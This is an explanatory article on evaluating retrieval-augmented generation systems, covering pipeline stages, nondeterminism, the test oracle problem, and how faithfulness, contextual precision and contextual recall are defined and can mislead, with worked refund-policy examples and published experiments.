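# Why retrieval-augmented generation systems are hard to evaluate: nondeterminism, faithfulness and the limits of conventional software testing

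## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what software testing assumes

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents. Software searches the collection for passages relevant to the question, puts them in the model's prompt with the question, and returns the text the model generates. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the technique under that name. It spread because a model's knowledge is limited to what its training covered. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives the examples of a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news, which no amount of training on public text covers.

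People who build a RAG system can test parts of it the way they test other software. The rest is hard to test that way because of how the system works.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose an online shop runs a RAG system over its help pages, and a customer types "How long do I have to get a refund?" The shop's policy page has two relevant sentences. One states that customers may return an item for a full refund within 30 days of delivery, and the other that sale items qualify for store credit only.

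Before the customer types anything, the software extracts the text of the pages and splits it into chunks, short pieces that it stores and retrieves as single units. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Splitting at a fixed length is fast and predictable, but it can separate text that belongs together. In the shop's case, a boundary could fall between the two sentences, and a search might then find the 30-day rule without its exception. Some newer methods have a language model pick the boundaries, which requires an extra pass over the whole collection.

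An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The vectors go into an index, a database that can find nearby vectors quickly.

When the question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and scores the chunks against it. In Lewis and colleagues' system, the probability of retrieving chunk *z* for question *x* was proportional to exp(**d**(*z*)·**q**(*x*)), the exponential of the inner product of the chunk vector **d**(*z*) and the question vector **q**(*x*). The system keeps the *k* best chunks, which is why this is called "top-*k* retrieval". Lewis and colleagues trained with *k* set to 5 or 10. Many systems also run a keyword search. Embeddings handle paraphrase well, such as "money back" for "refund", while keyword matching is more reliable for product names and order numbers.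 A reranker, often another language model, may then reorder the candidates so that the most relevant come first. Trimming the list helps because models use evidence less well when the prompt is long.

What survives is the retrieved context. The software pastes it into a template, and Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, give a typical one: "Context: [retrieved chunks]; Question: [query]; Answer using only the context." The model then generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The original design was a little different. One of its two variants scored an answer *y* separately with each chunk and added up the results, weighted by how well each chunk matched:

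p(*y*|*x*) ≈ Σ p(*z*|*x*) · p(*y*|*x*, *z*), summed over the top *k* chunks.

Putting everything into one prompt is now the default, since it works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt.

A wrong answer about refunds can start at any of these stages. In *RAG-TESTER*, Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) list bad text extraction, unsuitable chunk boundaries, inaccurate embeddings, retrieval errors, a truncated context, a poor prompt and the model itself as possible causes. A correct answer can also hide a failed retrieval. On one question set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, presumably using what the model had learned in training. Kim and colleagues write that a model cannot compensate for a failed retrieval. This is roughly true for private documents, but "30 days" is a good guess at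 any shop's refund period, and a tester who checks only the answer will not notice that the search found nothing.

In the pipeline above, the designer fixed the order of the steps. In agentic RAG, the model decides what to search for, how often, and when to stop. For Tang and colleagues, this is the only difference, so a system that always searches three times is not agentic, however elaborate it is. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) includes the prompt of a small agentic system. At each step, the model receives the question and the results of earlier searches, then chooses whether to search the documents or answer. It may rewrite the query and search again if the results could be better, up to a maximum number of steps. Two runs on the refund question (a run is one execution of the system on one question) can therefore involve different searches and different retrieved contexts before the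 model starts writing its answer.

### What a conventional test takes for granted

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, breaks a test into four parts: an input, the program, the program's output, and a test oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. Its running example is a function that returns true for leap years. For 1900 the function should return false, because 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Anyone can work out the correct answer from the rule, and the function returns the same value every time it is given the same year.

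A test like this relies on five things. The tester fixes the input. The output repeats. Someone knows the expected value beforehand. A coverage measure shows how much of the program the tests have exercised. And no component changes unless its owner changes it. Ordinary software breaks these rules now and then, when it calls an outside service for instance, but Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, point out that engineers can usually contain the exceptions. Now take the shop's developer, who writes the obvious test:

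```
answer = rag("How long do I have to get a refund?")
assert answer == "You have 30 days from delivery."
```

The test fixes the question, but the model also receives text from the document collection, which can change. Lewis and colleagues measured the effect of such a change by building one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from December 2018, then asking the same model about 82 political offices that had changed hands in between. When the index matched the year in question, the model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's index, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. They presented this as an advantage of RAG, and it is one, because updating the documents changes the answers without retraining. It also means that anyone who can edit a help page can change the outcome of the developer's test.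 Maiztegui and colleagues therefore count the document collection as part of the test case. Testing against a frozen copy solves most of the problem, but the test then uses pages that customers may no longer be getting.

The output can also be nondeterministic, meaning that it differs between runs with the same input and settings. A model that samples its tokens can write "You have 30 days from delivery" on one run and "Refunds are available for 30 days after delivery" on the next. Outputs may still differ when developers set the sampling temperature to zero, and repeated-run experiments have measured by how much. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares the result to flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others even though the code hasn't changed.

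Even if the output never varied, comparing it with an expected value would be unreliable, because similar wording is a poor guide to similar meaning. "Thirty days, counted from delivery" is correct but fails the test. "30 days from delivery, but sale items get store credit only" also fails, though it is a better answer than the developer's own. "You have 30 days from purchase" differs by only one word from the reference answer (the known good answer used in the test), but it will cost some customers their refund.

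Code coverage can be high even when a RAG system has barely been tested. The refund question executes nearly every line of the pipeline's code, as would a question about shipping, so line coverage approaches 100% after one test. But the behaviour that matters depends on the documents and the model's internals, and Ma and colleagues argue that counting paths and branches inside a model has little validity. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted alternative coverage measure for agents. For retrieval, Kim and colleagues propose measuring the share of chunks that a set of tests retrieves.

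Finally, the shop may not own the model. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, give the invented but plausible example of a home assistant that switches on the lights when a user says "It's too dark to read". Weeks later, it sometimes responds to the same words by politely offering to switch on a lamp, because the provider has silently updated the model. The developer's string comparisons don't help detect the drift. This is a regression, a loss of quality caused by a change to the system or to something it depends on, but nobody on the developer's team made the change. *Beyond Memorization* (2026), which tested models through their providers' interfaces, lists model updates, speed optimisations and distributed serving as undocumented reasons why repeated calls may differ. A developer whose refund answer changed overnight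 cannot easily tell from outside which of these was responsible.

### The oracle problem and correctness as a distribution

The test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour for a given input. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. The term "test oracle" dates from a 1978 paper by William Howden, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) is the standard survey. Where no specification or automatic check is good enough, a person has to judge the output, which is labour-intensive.

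Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The developer's exact match is sound as long as the policy stands, but far from complete. If the developer checks only that the answer contains "30 days", the test accepts many more good answers, but it is no longer sound because it also accepts "30 days from purchase". It is also still incomplete, since it rejects "thirty days". An LLM judge, a language model instructed to score or classify another system's output, can compare meanings and may do better on both counts. It guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, and Maiztegui and colleagues warn that its verdicts can be wrong or inconsistent.

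Barr and colleagues also allow for a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. This number can express uncertainty about whether an output is correct, but it does not account for outputs that vary between runs. RAG systems have both problems.

Huo and colleagues describe correctness in agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". Even with the question, documents and settings fixed, the system has some probability *p* of giving an acceptable answer, and the shop cares about *p*. Each test run samples only one answer. If *p* is 0.9, one customer in ten gets a bad answer, yet a single run passes 90% of the time and five runs all pass 59% of the time (0.9⁵), if the runs are independent. The shop therefore has to estimate how often the refund answer is correct and decide how often is enough.

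*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of test cases with four facets: the software under test, the goal, the oracles and the inputs. The software under test consists of a component (such as a prompt or an agent role), the model behind it and the configuration. Changing any of these makes a new system that may behave differently. The goal breaks down into properties that a tester can check, and the oracles evaluate those properties. The inputs are the questions and deliberate variations of them. For a RAG system, the obvious omission is the document collection, which the taxonomy does not list as a separate part of the software under test.

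The taxonomy's most useful idea is its split between two levels of oracle. An atomic oracle judges a single run, using string comparison, similarity of meaning, an LLM judge or a person. An aggregated oracle combines the atomic verdicts from several runs of the same input into one verdict. Dobslaw and colleagues would choose the combining rule according to the property being tested. A single violation in any run should fail a test that requires JSON (a standard layout for structured data), while a test for politeness can pass if a majority of runs are polite.

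If a system gives the wrong refund period in 30% of runs, a majority vote over five independent runs still passes it 84% of the time. The strict rule becomes more severe as the number of runs increases. A system that breaks the format once in a hundred runs passes a 20-run test 82% of the time, but a 100-run test only 37% of the time. An aggregated oracle is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states the number of runs and the failure rate they can tolerate. When Dobslaw and colleagues examined three popular open-source tools in early 2025 (Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard), they found no way to combine repeated runs of one input. Giskard could report a 70% pass rate across a dataset, but that figure does not distinguish hard questions from unstable ones.

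Huo and colleagues add that an agent's final answer is often the wrong thing to test. They want tests to examine its trajectory, the recorded sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and results. If an agent answers "30 days" without opening the policy page, the failure is visible only in its trajectory. Their checklist for organisations includes trajectory logging, acceptance criteria based on distributions of outcomes, and a complete trial in a copy of the production environment before release. They argue for these measures but report no experiment on whether teams that follow them ship fewer failures.

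### What ordinary tests still do well

A RAG system is mostly ordinary code. Ma and colleagues divide such applications into an outer shell, a layer that assembles prompts, and the model at the core, and find that established testing methods apply directly to the shell. A parser should extract the same text from the same policy page every time, and a unit test can check that it does. Conventional tests can also check retries, timeouts and response times under load. Developers can replace the model with a stub that returns fixed text and test everything around it as usual.

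Conventional tests also work for access control. If a staff-only page must never reach a customer, the test logs in as a customer, runs searches, and checks that no restricted chunk comes back. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a similar example, which checks whether one user can reach another user's stored memory. Output formats are nearly as easy to test. The system's output varies between runs, but a validator always gives the same result for the same text, so the check is conventional and the tester only has to decide how many runs to do.

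Retrieval suits conventional testing better than might be expected. Kim and colleagues note that under a fixed configuration, the embedding model, vector database and retrieval settings determine which chunks are returned. If the index is also frozen, "the refund chunk is among the top five for this question" is close to an ordinary test assertion with a known expected value. This no longer holds when a language model rewrites the query first, as in agentic RAG.

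Developers appear to focus their tests on the parts that are easiest to test. Hasan and colleagues studied 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications and found that over 70% of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflows, under 5% to the part that the model drives, and about 1% to prompts. They call the neglect of prompts a blind spot. This may be a little harsh, because they counted only functions in files with conventional test names and would have missed teams that score their prompts in a separate evaluation script. Still, every test in a suite with this balance can pass while the shop's customers read the wrong refund period.

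### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers have studied the harder part of the problem in several ways, and each method limits what they can conclude. They can identify some errors that a metric will always miss by reading its definition. For example, faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved context supports, so an answer that repeats a retrieved but outdated refund page gets a perfect score. The definition can't show how often this happens. Researchers can also run an unchanged system repeatedly to measure how much its output varies, and hold one component fixed at a time to find where the variation starts. But measuring variation won't reveal a wrong answer that the system gives every time.

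Comparing automatic scores with human labels tests whether the scores match human judgment, but only for the questions and annotators used. Experimenters who plant errors can count how many a metric catches, though planted errors may be cruder than natural ones. Test-generation experiments compare ways of finding failures, and their failure counts depend on how accurately the oracle judges each output. Reports from deployed systems draw on real users and documents but seldom include a comparison group. Statistical analysis adds no new observations, but a team can use it to work out how many questions and runs it needs to tell a real difference between two versions from noise.

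## What faithfulness, contextual precision and contextual recall measure

Faithfulness, contextual precision and contextual recall are scores, normally between 0 and 1, that a tool computes separately for each question. Faithfulness compares the answer with the retrieved context. Contextual precision and contextual recall rate the retrieved context, usually against a reference answer. An LLM judge makes most of the assessments, and the tool calculates the scores from them.

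*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) started this way of scoring RAG systems. Developers usually have no reference answers, so the paper defined three metrics designed to work without them: faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance. Ragas has since become a widely copied open-source tool with many more metrics, and the testing tool DeepEval offers metrics under nearly the same names. The two tools use different formulas, so switching between them can change a score even when the RAG system stays the same.

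### Faithfulness

Es and colleagues compute faithfulness with two prompts to a language model. One prompt contains the question and the answer and asks the model to break each sentence into short statements. The other contains the retrieved context and the statements, and asks the model to explain briefly and then decide, for each statement, whether the context supports it. The score is

F = |V| / |S|,

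where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the model judged supported.

Ragas still uses this formula. *Faithfulness*, a page in its current documentation, includes an example where the context describes Einstein as German-born and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879. The answer being tested is that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The context supports one of the answer's two claims, the country, but not the other, the date, so the score is 0.5.

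DeepEval's *Faithfulness* defines the same kind of fraction but counts a claim as truthful if it doesn't contradict any fact in the retrieved context. Suppose the shop's system retrieves both sentences of the refund policy and answers: "You can get a full refund within 30 days. The period starts at delivery. Sale items get store credit only. We email you a return label within an hour." The context supports the first three claims and contains nothing about return labels. A metric that requires support gives this answer 3/4 = 0.75. Under DeepEval's definition the score is 4/4 = 1.0, even though the system made up the claim about the return label, because nothing in the context contradicts it.

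DeepEval's `penalize_ambiguous_claims` option would lower the score to 0.75, but it is off by default. The documentation is inconsistent on this point. According to an FAQ on the same page, a true claim missing from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, which is correct only when the option is on. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, also describes the metric on its platform as a count of claims that the context supports.

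*Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, a blog post by a developer who posts as eyanpen, shows the effect of the default. The question was about a procedure in 5G networks, and the search returned only tables of contents from the technical standards. The system wrote a detailed answer anyway. The judge could neither confirm nor reject any of its 20 claims, and DeepEval scored the answer 1.00. With the option to penalize such claims turned on, the same verdicts give 0.00. This is a single blog post, but the result follows from the metric's definition. The option can also penalize harmless sentences. In the same example, the judge marked a summary sentence as unverifiable because the context contained the details but not the summary.

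Replacing DeepEval's LLM judge with a model called Jev also changes the metric. The score then combines three judgments: whether the context supports every claim (weight 2), whether no claim contradicts the context (weight 1), and how much of the answer is grounded (weight 1). If Jev judged perfectly, an answer that the context neither supports nor contradicts would score about 0.25, compared with 1.0 under the default.

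Faithfulness scores also depend on whether the judge sees the chunks together. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which evaluates RAG across text, images, audio and video, used a version of Ragas that checks each claim against one retrieved document at a time, because the documents would not all fit in the prompt. Kim and colleagues give an example where this would go wrong. One chunk gives a company's revenue as $8 million in 2023, another gives $10 million in 2024, and the system answers that revenue rose by 25%. Only the two chunks together support the claim, so faithfulness is 1.0 if the judge checks them jointly and 0 if it checks them separately.

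### Contextual precision

Contextual precision starts with a verdict on each retrieved chunk, relevant or not. Let *v*ₖ be 1 if the chunk at rank *k* is relevant and 0 otherwise, let *P*ₖ be the share of relevant chunks among the top *k*, and let *K* be the number of chunks retrieved. At least three formulas go by the name "context precision" or "contextual precision":

- Plain fraction: Σ *v*ₖ / *K*
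- Average precision: Σ (*P*ₖ · *v*ₖ) / Σ *v*ₖ
- The same sum divided by *K*: Σ (*P*ₖ · *v*ₖ) / *K*

The same relevance verdicts on the same search can give three different scores, depending on the formula. Suppose the system retrieves five chunks, and those at ranks 1, 3 and 4 are relevant. The plain fraction of relevant chunks is 3/5 = 0.60. For average precision, *P*₁ = 1, *P*₃ = 2/3 and *P*₄ = 3/4, which add up to 2.42. Dividing that sum by the three relevant chunks gives 0.81, and dividing it by all five retrieved chunks gives 0.48.

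Ragas' *Context Precision* and DeepEval's *Contextual Precision* both use average precision, which DeepEval calls "weighted cumulative precision". Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, divides the sum by *K*. Kim and colleagues and Splunk's *Context Precision* define the metric as the plain fraction of chunks that are relevant. Datadog took the metric from Ragas for its *Ragas Evaluations* and deliberately changed it to the plain fraction. An older version of Ragas' *Context Precision* page added to the confusion by introducing the metric as the proportion of relevant chunks directly above the formula for average precision.

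The choice matters because the formulas respond to different changes in the search:

| Retrieved chunks | Plain fraction | Average precision | Sum divided by *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 chunks, relevant at ranks 1, 3 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 5 chunks, relevant at ranks 1, 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 10 chunks, relevant at ranks 1, 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| 5 chunks, relevant at rank 1 only | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

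Moving the relevant chunks to the top raises average precision but doesn't change the plain fraction of relevant chunks. Average precision is therefore a sensible way to test a reranker, and DeepEval justifies it on the grounds that models tend to give more weight to earlier chunks. But adding five irrelevant chunks at the bottom doesn't lower it. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), whose *ragR* package brings the Ragas metrics to the R programming language, point out that average precision therefore cannot measure how much irrelevant material the system retrieves. A shop deciding whether to retrieve five chunks or ten would learn more from the plain fraction.

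The original paper's context relevance metric did penalise irrelevant material. Es and colleagues asked a model to copy out the sentences needed to answer the question, then divided the number of copied sentences by the total number in the context. They found this the hardest of their three metrics to get right because the model had difficulty picking out the crucial sentences, especially from long contexts.

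Average precision can also rise when the search gets worse. In the table's last row, if the search had returned irrelevant chunks at ranks 3 and 4 instead of relevant ones, the score would have risen from 0.81 to 1.00, because the formula divides by the number of relevant chunks the system retrieved and ignores those it missed.

Tools also differ in how the judge decides whether a chunk is relevant. DeepEval compares each chunk with a reference answer. Ragas's standard metric does the same, but its context utilization variant compares each chunk with the answer the system gave. If an outdated page leads the shop's system to answer "14 days", the variant will count that page as useful. If the developer has the identifiers of the right chunks, Ragas can compare identifiers without a judge, and the score is again the plain fraction.

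### Contextual recall and answer relevancy

Contextual recall measures whether the search found what a good answer needs. The judge splits the reference answer into claims and checks each one against the retrieved context:

contextual recall = reference claims that the context supports / all claims in the reference answer.

Ragas' *Context Recall* and DeepEval's *Contextual Recall* both use this formula. The calculation closely resembles the one for faithfulness, but with the reference answer in place of the system's answer. Recall always needs a reference because nobody can tell what is missing without knowing what should be there. The ideal reference would be a list of all the chunks that answer the question, but compiling one takes a long time, so Ragas uses the reference answer instead.

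The score then depends on how the judge splits that answer. Promptfoo's *Context recall* gives an example in which the reference is "Python was created by Guido van Rossum in 1991" and the context contains only the year. Promptfoo splits the sentence into the creator and the year and scores it 0.5. The documentation of ValidMind, a platform that wraps the Ragas metrics, still has an earlier version of the metric that counts whole sentences. That version can only score the example 0 or 1.

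In the refund policy example, recall also depends on how the reference is written and split into claims. Suppose the search finds the 30-day rule but not the sale exception. If the judge splits the reference into "full refund within 30 days of delivery" and "store credit only for sale items", recall is 0.5. If it treats the 30 days and the delivery date as separate claims, recall is 0.67. If the person who wrote the reference forgot about sale items, recall is 1.0.

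Answer relevancy, the remaining metric in common use, measures whether the answer addresses the question. In the version by Es and colleagues, a language model reads the answer and writes *n* questions that it could be answering. An embedding model turns these questions and the original *q* into vectors, and the score is their average similarity:

AR = (1/*n*) Σ sim(*q*, *qᵢ*),

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In Kim and colleagues' revenue example, two generated questions with similarities of 0.94 and 0.90 give a score of 0.92. Truth plays no part. "You have 90 days to get a refund" would lead the model to write much the same questions as the correct answer, and would score about as well.

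These metrics work badly when the system declines to answer. Rehman and colleagues note that in their implementation "I don't know" scores zero for answer relevancy and contains no factual statements for faithfulness to check. The answer relevancy score is zero even when the shop's pages don't cover the customer's question and declining is the right response. Rehman and colleagues left such questions out of their study for this reason. A developer who wants to test refusals needs a separate check for them.

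### A biomedical experiment with and without retrieval

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran a controlled comparison that shows these definitions at work. They took 250 question-answer pairs from BioASQ, a collection of questions by biomedical experts, and 40,181 passages from research abstracts, which they split into 45,491 chunks. The generator was always GPT-4o-mini with the same prompt, and each strategy returned ten chunks. Only the retrieval strategy changed:

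- Dense search returned the ten chunks whose vectors were closest to the question's.
- Hybrid search combined this ranking with a keyword ranking.
- Reranking took 30 candidates from dense search and had another model score each one together with the question.
- Multi-query expansion had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the question three times, searched for each version and merged the results.
- Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) picked chunks that were relevant to the question but unlike the chunks it had already picked.

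In a sixth condition, the system retrieved nothing. DeepEval scored all the answers on four metrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives the mean scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Strategy | Contextual precision | Contextual recall | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.809 [0.766, 0.846] | 0.887 [0.856, 0.921] | 0.897 [0.875, 0.918] | 0.695 [0.661, 0.726] |
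| Hybrid | 0.817 [0.782, 0.853] | 0.874 [0.839, 0.907] | 0.893 [0.870, 0.914] | 0.696 [0.664, 0.731] |
| Reranking | 0.852 [0.818, 0.885] | 0.852 [0.814, 0.889] | 0.902 [0.879, 0.922] | 0.701 [0.669, 0.737] |
| Multi-query | 0.671 [0.630, 0.709] | 0.839 [0.804, 0.877] | 0.897 [0.876, 0.917] | 0.680 [0.647, 0.714] |
| MMR | 0.824 [0.788, 0.859] | 0.775 [0.728, 0.813] | 0.893 [0.871, 0.913] | 0.658 [0.620, 0.692] |
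| No context | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.978 [0.965, 0.990] | 0.287 [0.246, 0.329] |

The system with no documents got the best faithfulness score, 0.978 against about 0.90 for the others. Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval checks for claims that contradict the context, and an empty context contains nothing to contradict. Under that definition the score should be exactly 1.0, so the judge presumably made a few mistakes. A metric that requires the context to support each claim would have scored every factual claim in those answers as 0.

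The low answer relevancy in that condition (0.287) is harder to interpret. Bal and Puhan take it as evidence that the model's own biomedical knowledge isn't enough for these questions, and describe the answers as generic. But their prompt tells the model to use only the provided documents and to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the documents fall short. They write that they kept the prompt the same throughout. If that includes the no-context condition, a model that followed instructions would have declined every question, and the score would mostly reflect how the metric treats refusals.

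Faithfulness scores barely varied across the five strategies, from 0.893 to 0.902. Bal and Puhan also conclude from this that a careful prompt suppresses hallucination whatever the search returns. The scores can't support that conclusion, because by default DeepEval doesn't count an unsupported claim against the answer. A model that filled gaps in the context with invented claims could have produced the same scores. Contextual recall varied far more, from 0.775 to 0.887, which means some strategies left more gaps to fill.

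Multi-query expansion clearly had the lowest contextual precision. Bal and Puhan, who describe the metric as the fraction of relevant chunks, attribute the low score to irrelevant passages retrieved by the rephrased questions. But according to its documentation, DeepEval computes average precision, which also depends on the order of the chunks. The merging step ranked each passage by how many versions of the question had found it, and broke ties by document identifier. With only three versions, many passages must have tied, and their arbitrary order may account for part of the low score. Reporting the fraction of relevant chunks would have helped to separate the two explanations.

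Reranking has the highest precision in the table, but its lead is uncertain because its interval overlaps with those of dense search, hybrid search and MMR. GPT-4o-mini was also judging its own answers. Bal and Puhan acknowledge that it may favour its own style, and they had no human ratings to check it against. This is a bigger concern for the absolute scores than for the comparison between retrieval strategies, where the same bias applies to every row.

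### Faithfulness and correctness

A faithful answer can be wrong because the retrieved page is outdated, contains a mistake, or is accurate but about something else. If a customer asks about a refund for a laptop and the search returns the refund rules for phones, an answer that repeats those rules is faithful to its context but does not answer the customer's question.

Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026), in *Automated Call for Action*, measured how often this last problem occurs in one system. They built a prototype to help Dutch environmental inspectors screen incidents at two coke plants owned by the same steel producer. For each incident, the system retrieved permit conditions and wrote a report citing them. There were 42 conditions, many with similar wording, and some applied to only one plant. Jurkevicius and Hsu ran four versions of the retrieval step on 74 incidents from March 2025 and counted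 the reports that cited a condition that applied only to the other plant.

With hybrid search, the wrong-plant rate was 58.1% of reports. Adding a reranker lowered it to 47.3%. The rate was zero in a version that moved the other plant's conditions to the bottom of the list, and 29.7% in a simpler version that retrieved only three conditions. Across all four versions, Ragas faithfulness, calculated over the whole report, stayed between 0.79 and 0.83, and contextual precision stayed between 0.93 and 1.00. When Jurkevicius and Hsu scored one set of reports twice, the Ragas scores moved by up to 0.03, so most of the spread in faithfulness could be noise. A team watching only these two metrics would have had no reason to suspect such large differences in the wrong-plant rate.

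They also calculated faithfulness for just the legal parts of each report, where it varied more, from 0.54 to 0.65. The version with no wrong-plant reports scored highest, but the version with the second-fewest scored lowest, so this score wasn't a reliable warning either. A rule about which plant each condition applies to exposed the fault. They used the same labels to fix the ranking and to check it, so the count of zero wrong-plant reports shows that the fix worked as designed. They did not test whether the system then cited the right conditions for each incident.

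The reverse case is an answer that is true but unfaithful, such as a correct guess of 30 days when the search found nothing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), a report on testing applications built on language models, lists "correct but unsupported" answers as a separate failure mode. Such an answer is a problem even though the customer got the right information, because it will stay the same when the shop changes its policy. Nobody can trace it to a source either, which matters a good deal in law or medicine. A metric that requires support catches this case, which a metric that only looks for contradictions usually misses.

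Faithfulness is evidence about how the model used its context. To find out whether the answer is true, a team has to compare it with a reference answer or another source they trust more than the retrieved pages.

### Averages and thresholds

Faithfulness is the fraction of an answer's claims that the retrieved context supports, and every claim counts equally. If an answer makes ten claims and one is unsupported, the score is 0.9, even if that claim is the refund deadline and the other nine are minor details about the returns desk. Longer answers also dilute errors. An answer with one supported and one unsupported claim scores 0.5, and adding eight more supported claims raises the score to 0.9 even though the unsupported claim is still there.

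A tool turns a score into a pass or fail by comparing it with a threshold. DeepEval's default is 0.5, so an answer can pass when the context contradicts half of its claims. The documentation's sample code uses 0.7, which the ten-claim answer would still pass. DeepEval also has a strict mode that accepts only a perfect score. This suits answers about a refund deadline or a drug dose, but a single wrong verdict by the judge will fail a good answer, and a longer answer gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Rounding can also cause a false failure in Ragas, whose documentation shows a perfect ranking scored as 0.9999999999, which would fail a test that requires 1.

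The score can also depend on how the judge splits the answer into claims. The judge might treat "You have 30 days from purchase" as a single false claim, which scores 0, or split it into a correct claim about the length of the period and a false one about when it starts, which scores 0.5 and meets the default threshold.

Averaging over a test set also hides how errors are distributed. Suppose the shop runs 100 questions and gets a mean faithfulness of 0.90. Perhaps 90 answers are perfect and ten are entirely invented, or perhaps every answer has ten claims and one of them is false. At a threshold of 0.5, the pass rate is 90% in the first case and 100% in the second. In strict mode, it is 90% in the first and 0% in the second. The two cases call for very different responses, so the shop needs to see the distribution of scores and read the failed claims.

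Bal and Puhan averaged the four metrics into a composite, which came to 0.827 for reranking and 0.822 for dense search. Reranking gained 4.3 points of precision over dense search and lost 3.5 points of recall, and these differences nearly cancel out in the composite. Averaging also gives a point of precision the same weight as a point of recall, though their relative value depends on the application. None of these averages covers questions that were not asked, and Kim and colleagues' measure of chunk coverage is meant to expose that gap.

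### Telling retrieval faults from generation faults

The metrics are most useful together for finding which part of the system failed. Commey recommends evaluating retrieval and generation separately for this reason. The table uses the refund question again, with two claims in the reference answer: a full refund within 30 days of delivery, and store credit only for sale items. It assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

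| The search found | The system answered | Contextual recall | Faithfulness, support required | Faithfulness, only contradiction counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both policy sentences | "You have 60 days." | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The 30-day sentence only | "You have 30 days from delivery." | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| An outdated page with a 14-day limit | "You have 14 days." | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nothing about refunds | "You have 30 days from delivery." | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

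The 60-day answer is a generation fault, since the model had the necessary information. A developer who saw only that the answer was wrong might have spent a week improving the search. The next two answers are faithful, and their low recall suggests a problem with the search, the chunk boundaries or the document collection. High recall with low contextual precision would suggest that the right chunks are present but badly ranked, so the developer should check the reranker.

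The last answer is the hardest to diagnose. DeepEval's documentation attributes low faithfulness to generation, and a stricter prompt could indeed have made the model decline. But the search had failed to retrieve the information the model needed, so fixing the prompt alone would leave the customer without an answer. It makes sense to check recall first and to use faithfulness to judge the generator only once the context is adequate. Under the contradiction-only definition of faithfulness, recall is the only score in that row that shows anything went wrong.

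This kind of diagnosis needs reference answers, which Es and colleagues had set out to avoid. Jurkevicius and Hsu had none, so they could not calculate contextual recall. The shop would have to write a correct answer for each test question and revise it whenever the policy changes. If nobody updates the answer, a search that finds last year's page will get a recall of 1.0, and one that finds the current page will score lower.

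## Repeated-run experiments: where variation comes from

Repeated-run experiments measure variation without any reference answers, and if the system logs its steps, the logs show roughly where two runs part ways.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates variation caused by the random choice of tokens from variation caused by everything around it, including the server hardware, the retrieved text and live data. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of pseudo-random draws, makes only the token choices repeatable, and only if everything else stays the same. A developer who has fixed the seed and still gets two different refund answers has to look elsewhere for the cause, and it makes sense to start at the beginning of the pipeline.

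### Embeddings and the index

The vector for the question could in principle change from run to run. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, checked this with their test tool, ReproRAG. They embedded the same texts five times with each of three models, at four numerical precisions, with the software's determinism settings on and off. Each of the 24 combinations produced identical vectors in all five runs. Turning the determinism settings off only made the software 10–15% faster.

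Changing the precision (the number format used in the calculations) did shift the vectors. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers moved them by a distance of about 0.0006, and switching to a coarser 16-bit format moved them by about 0.006. Wang and Tallent call these shifts small but did not measure their effect on search results. A shift of this size should matter only when two chunks nearly tie for the last place in the top *k*. Precision is still worth recording, as a library version is.

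Swapping the embedding model has a far larger effect. In a test with exact search on 5,000 passages and 100 queries, any two of the three models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. Developers therefore need to rerun retrieval tests when they change the embedding model, although this variation isn't nondeterminism, since a developer who keeps one model will never see it. The size of the disagreement is a little doubtful because the two lowest figures both involve Qwen3-0.6B-Base, whose name suggests it is a general language model rather than one of Qwen's embedding models. The remaining pair, BGE and E5, shared 54%.

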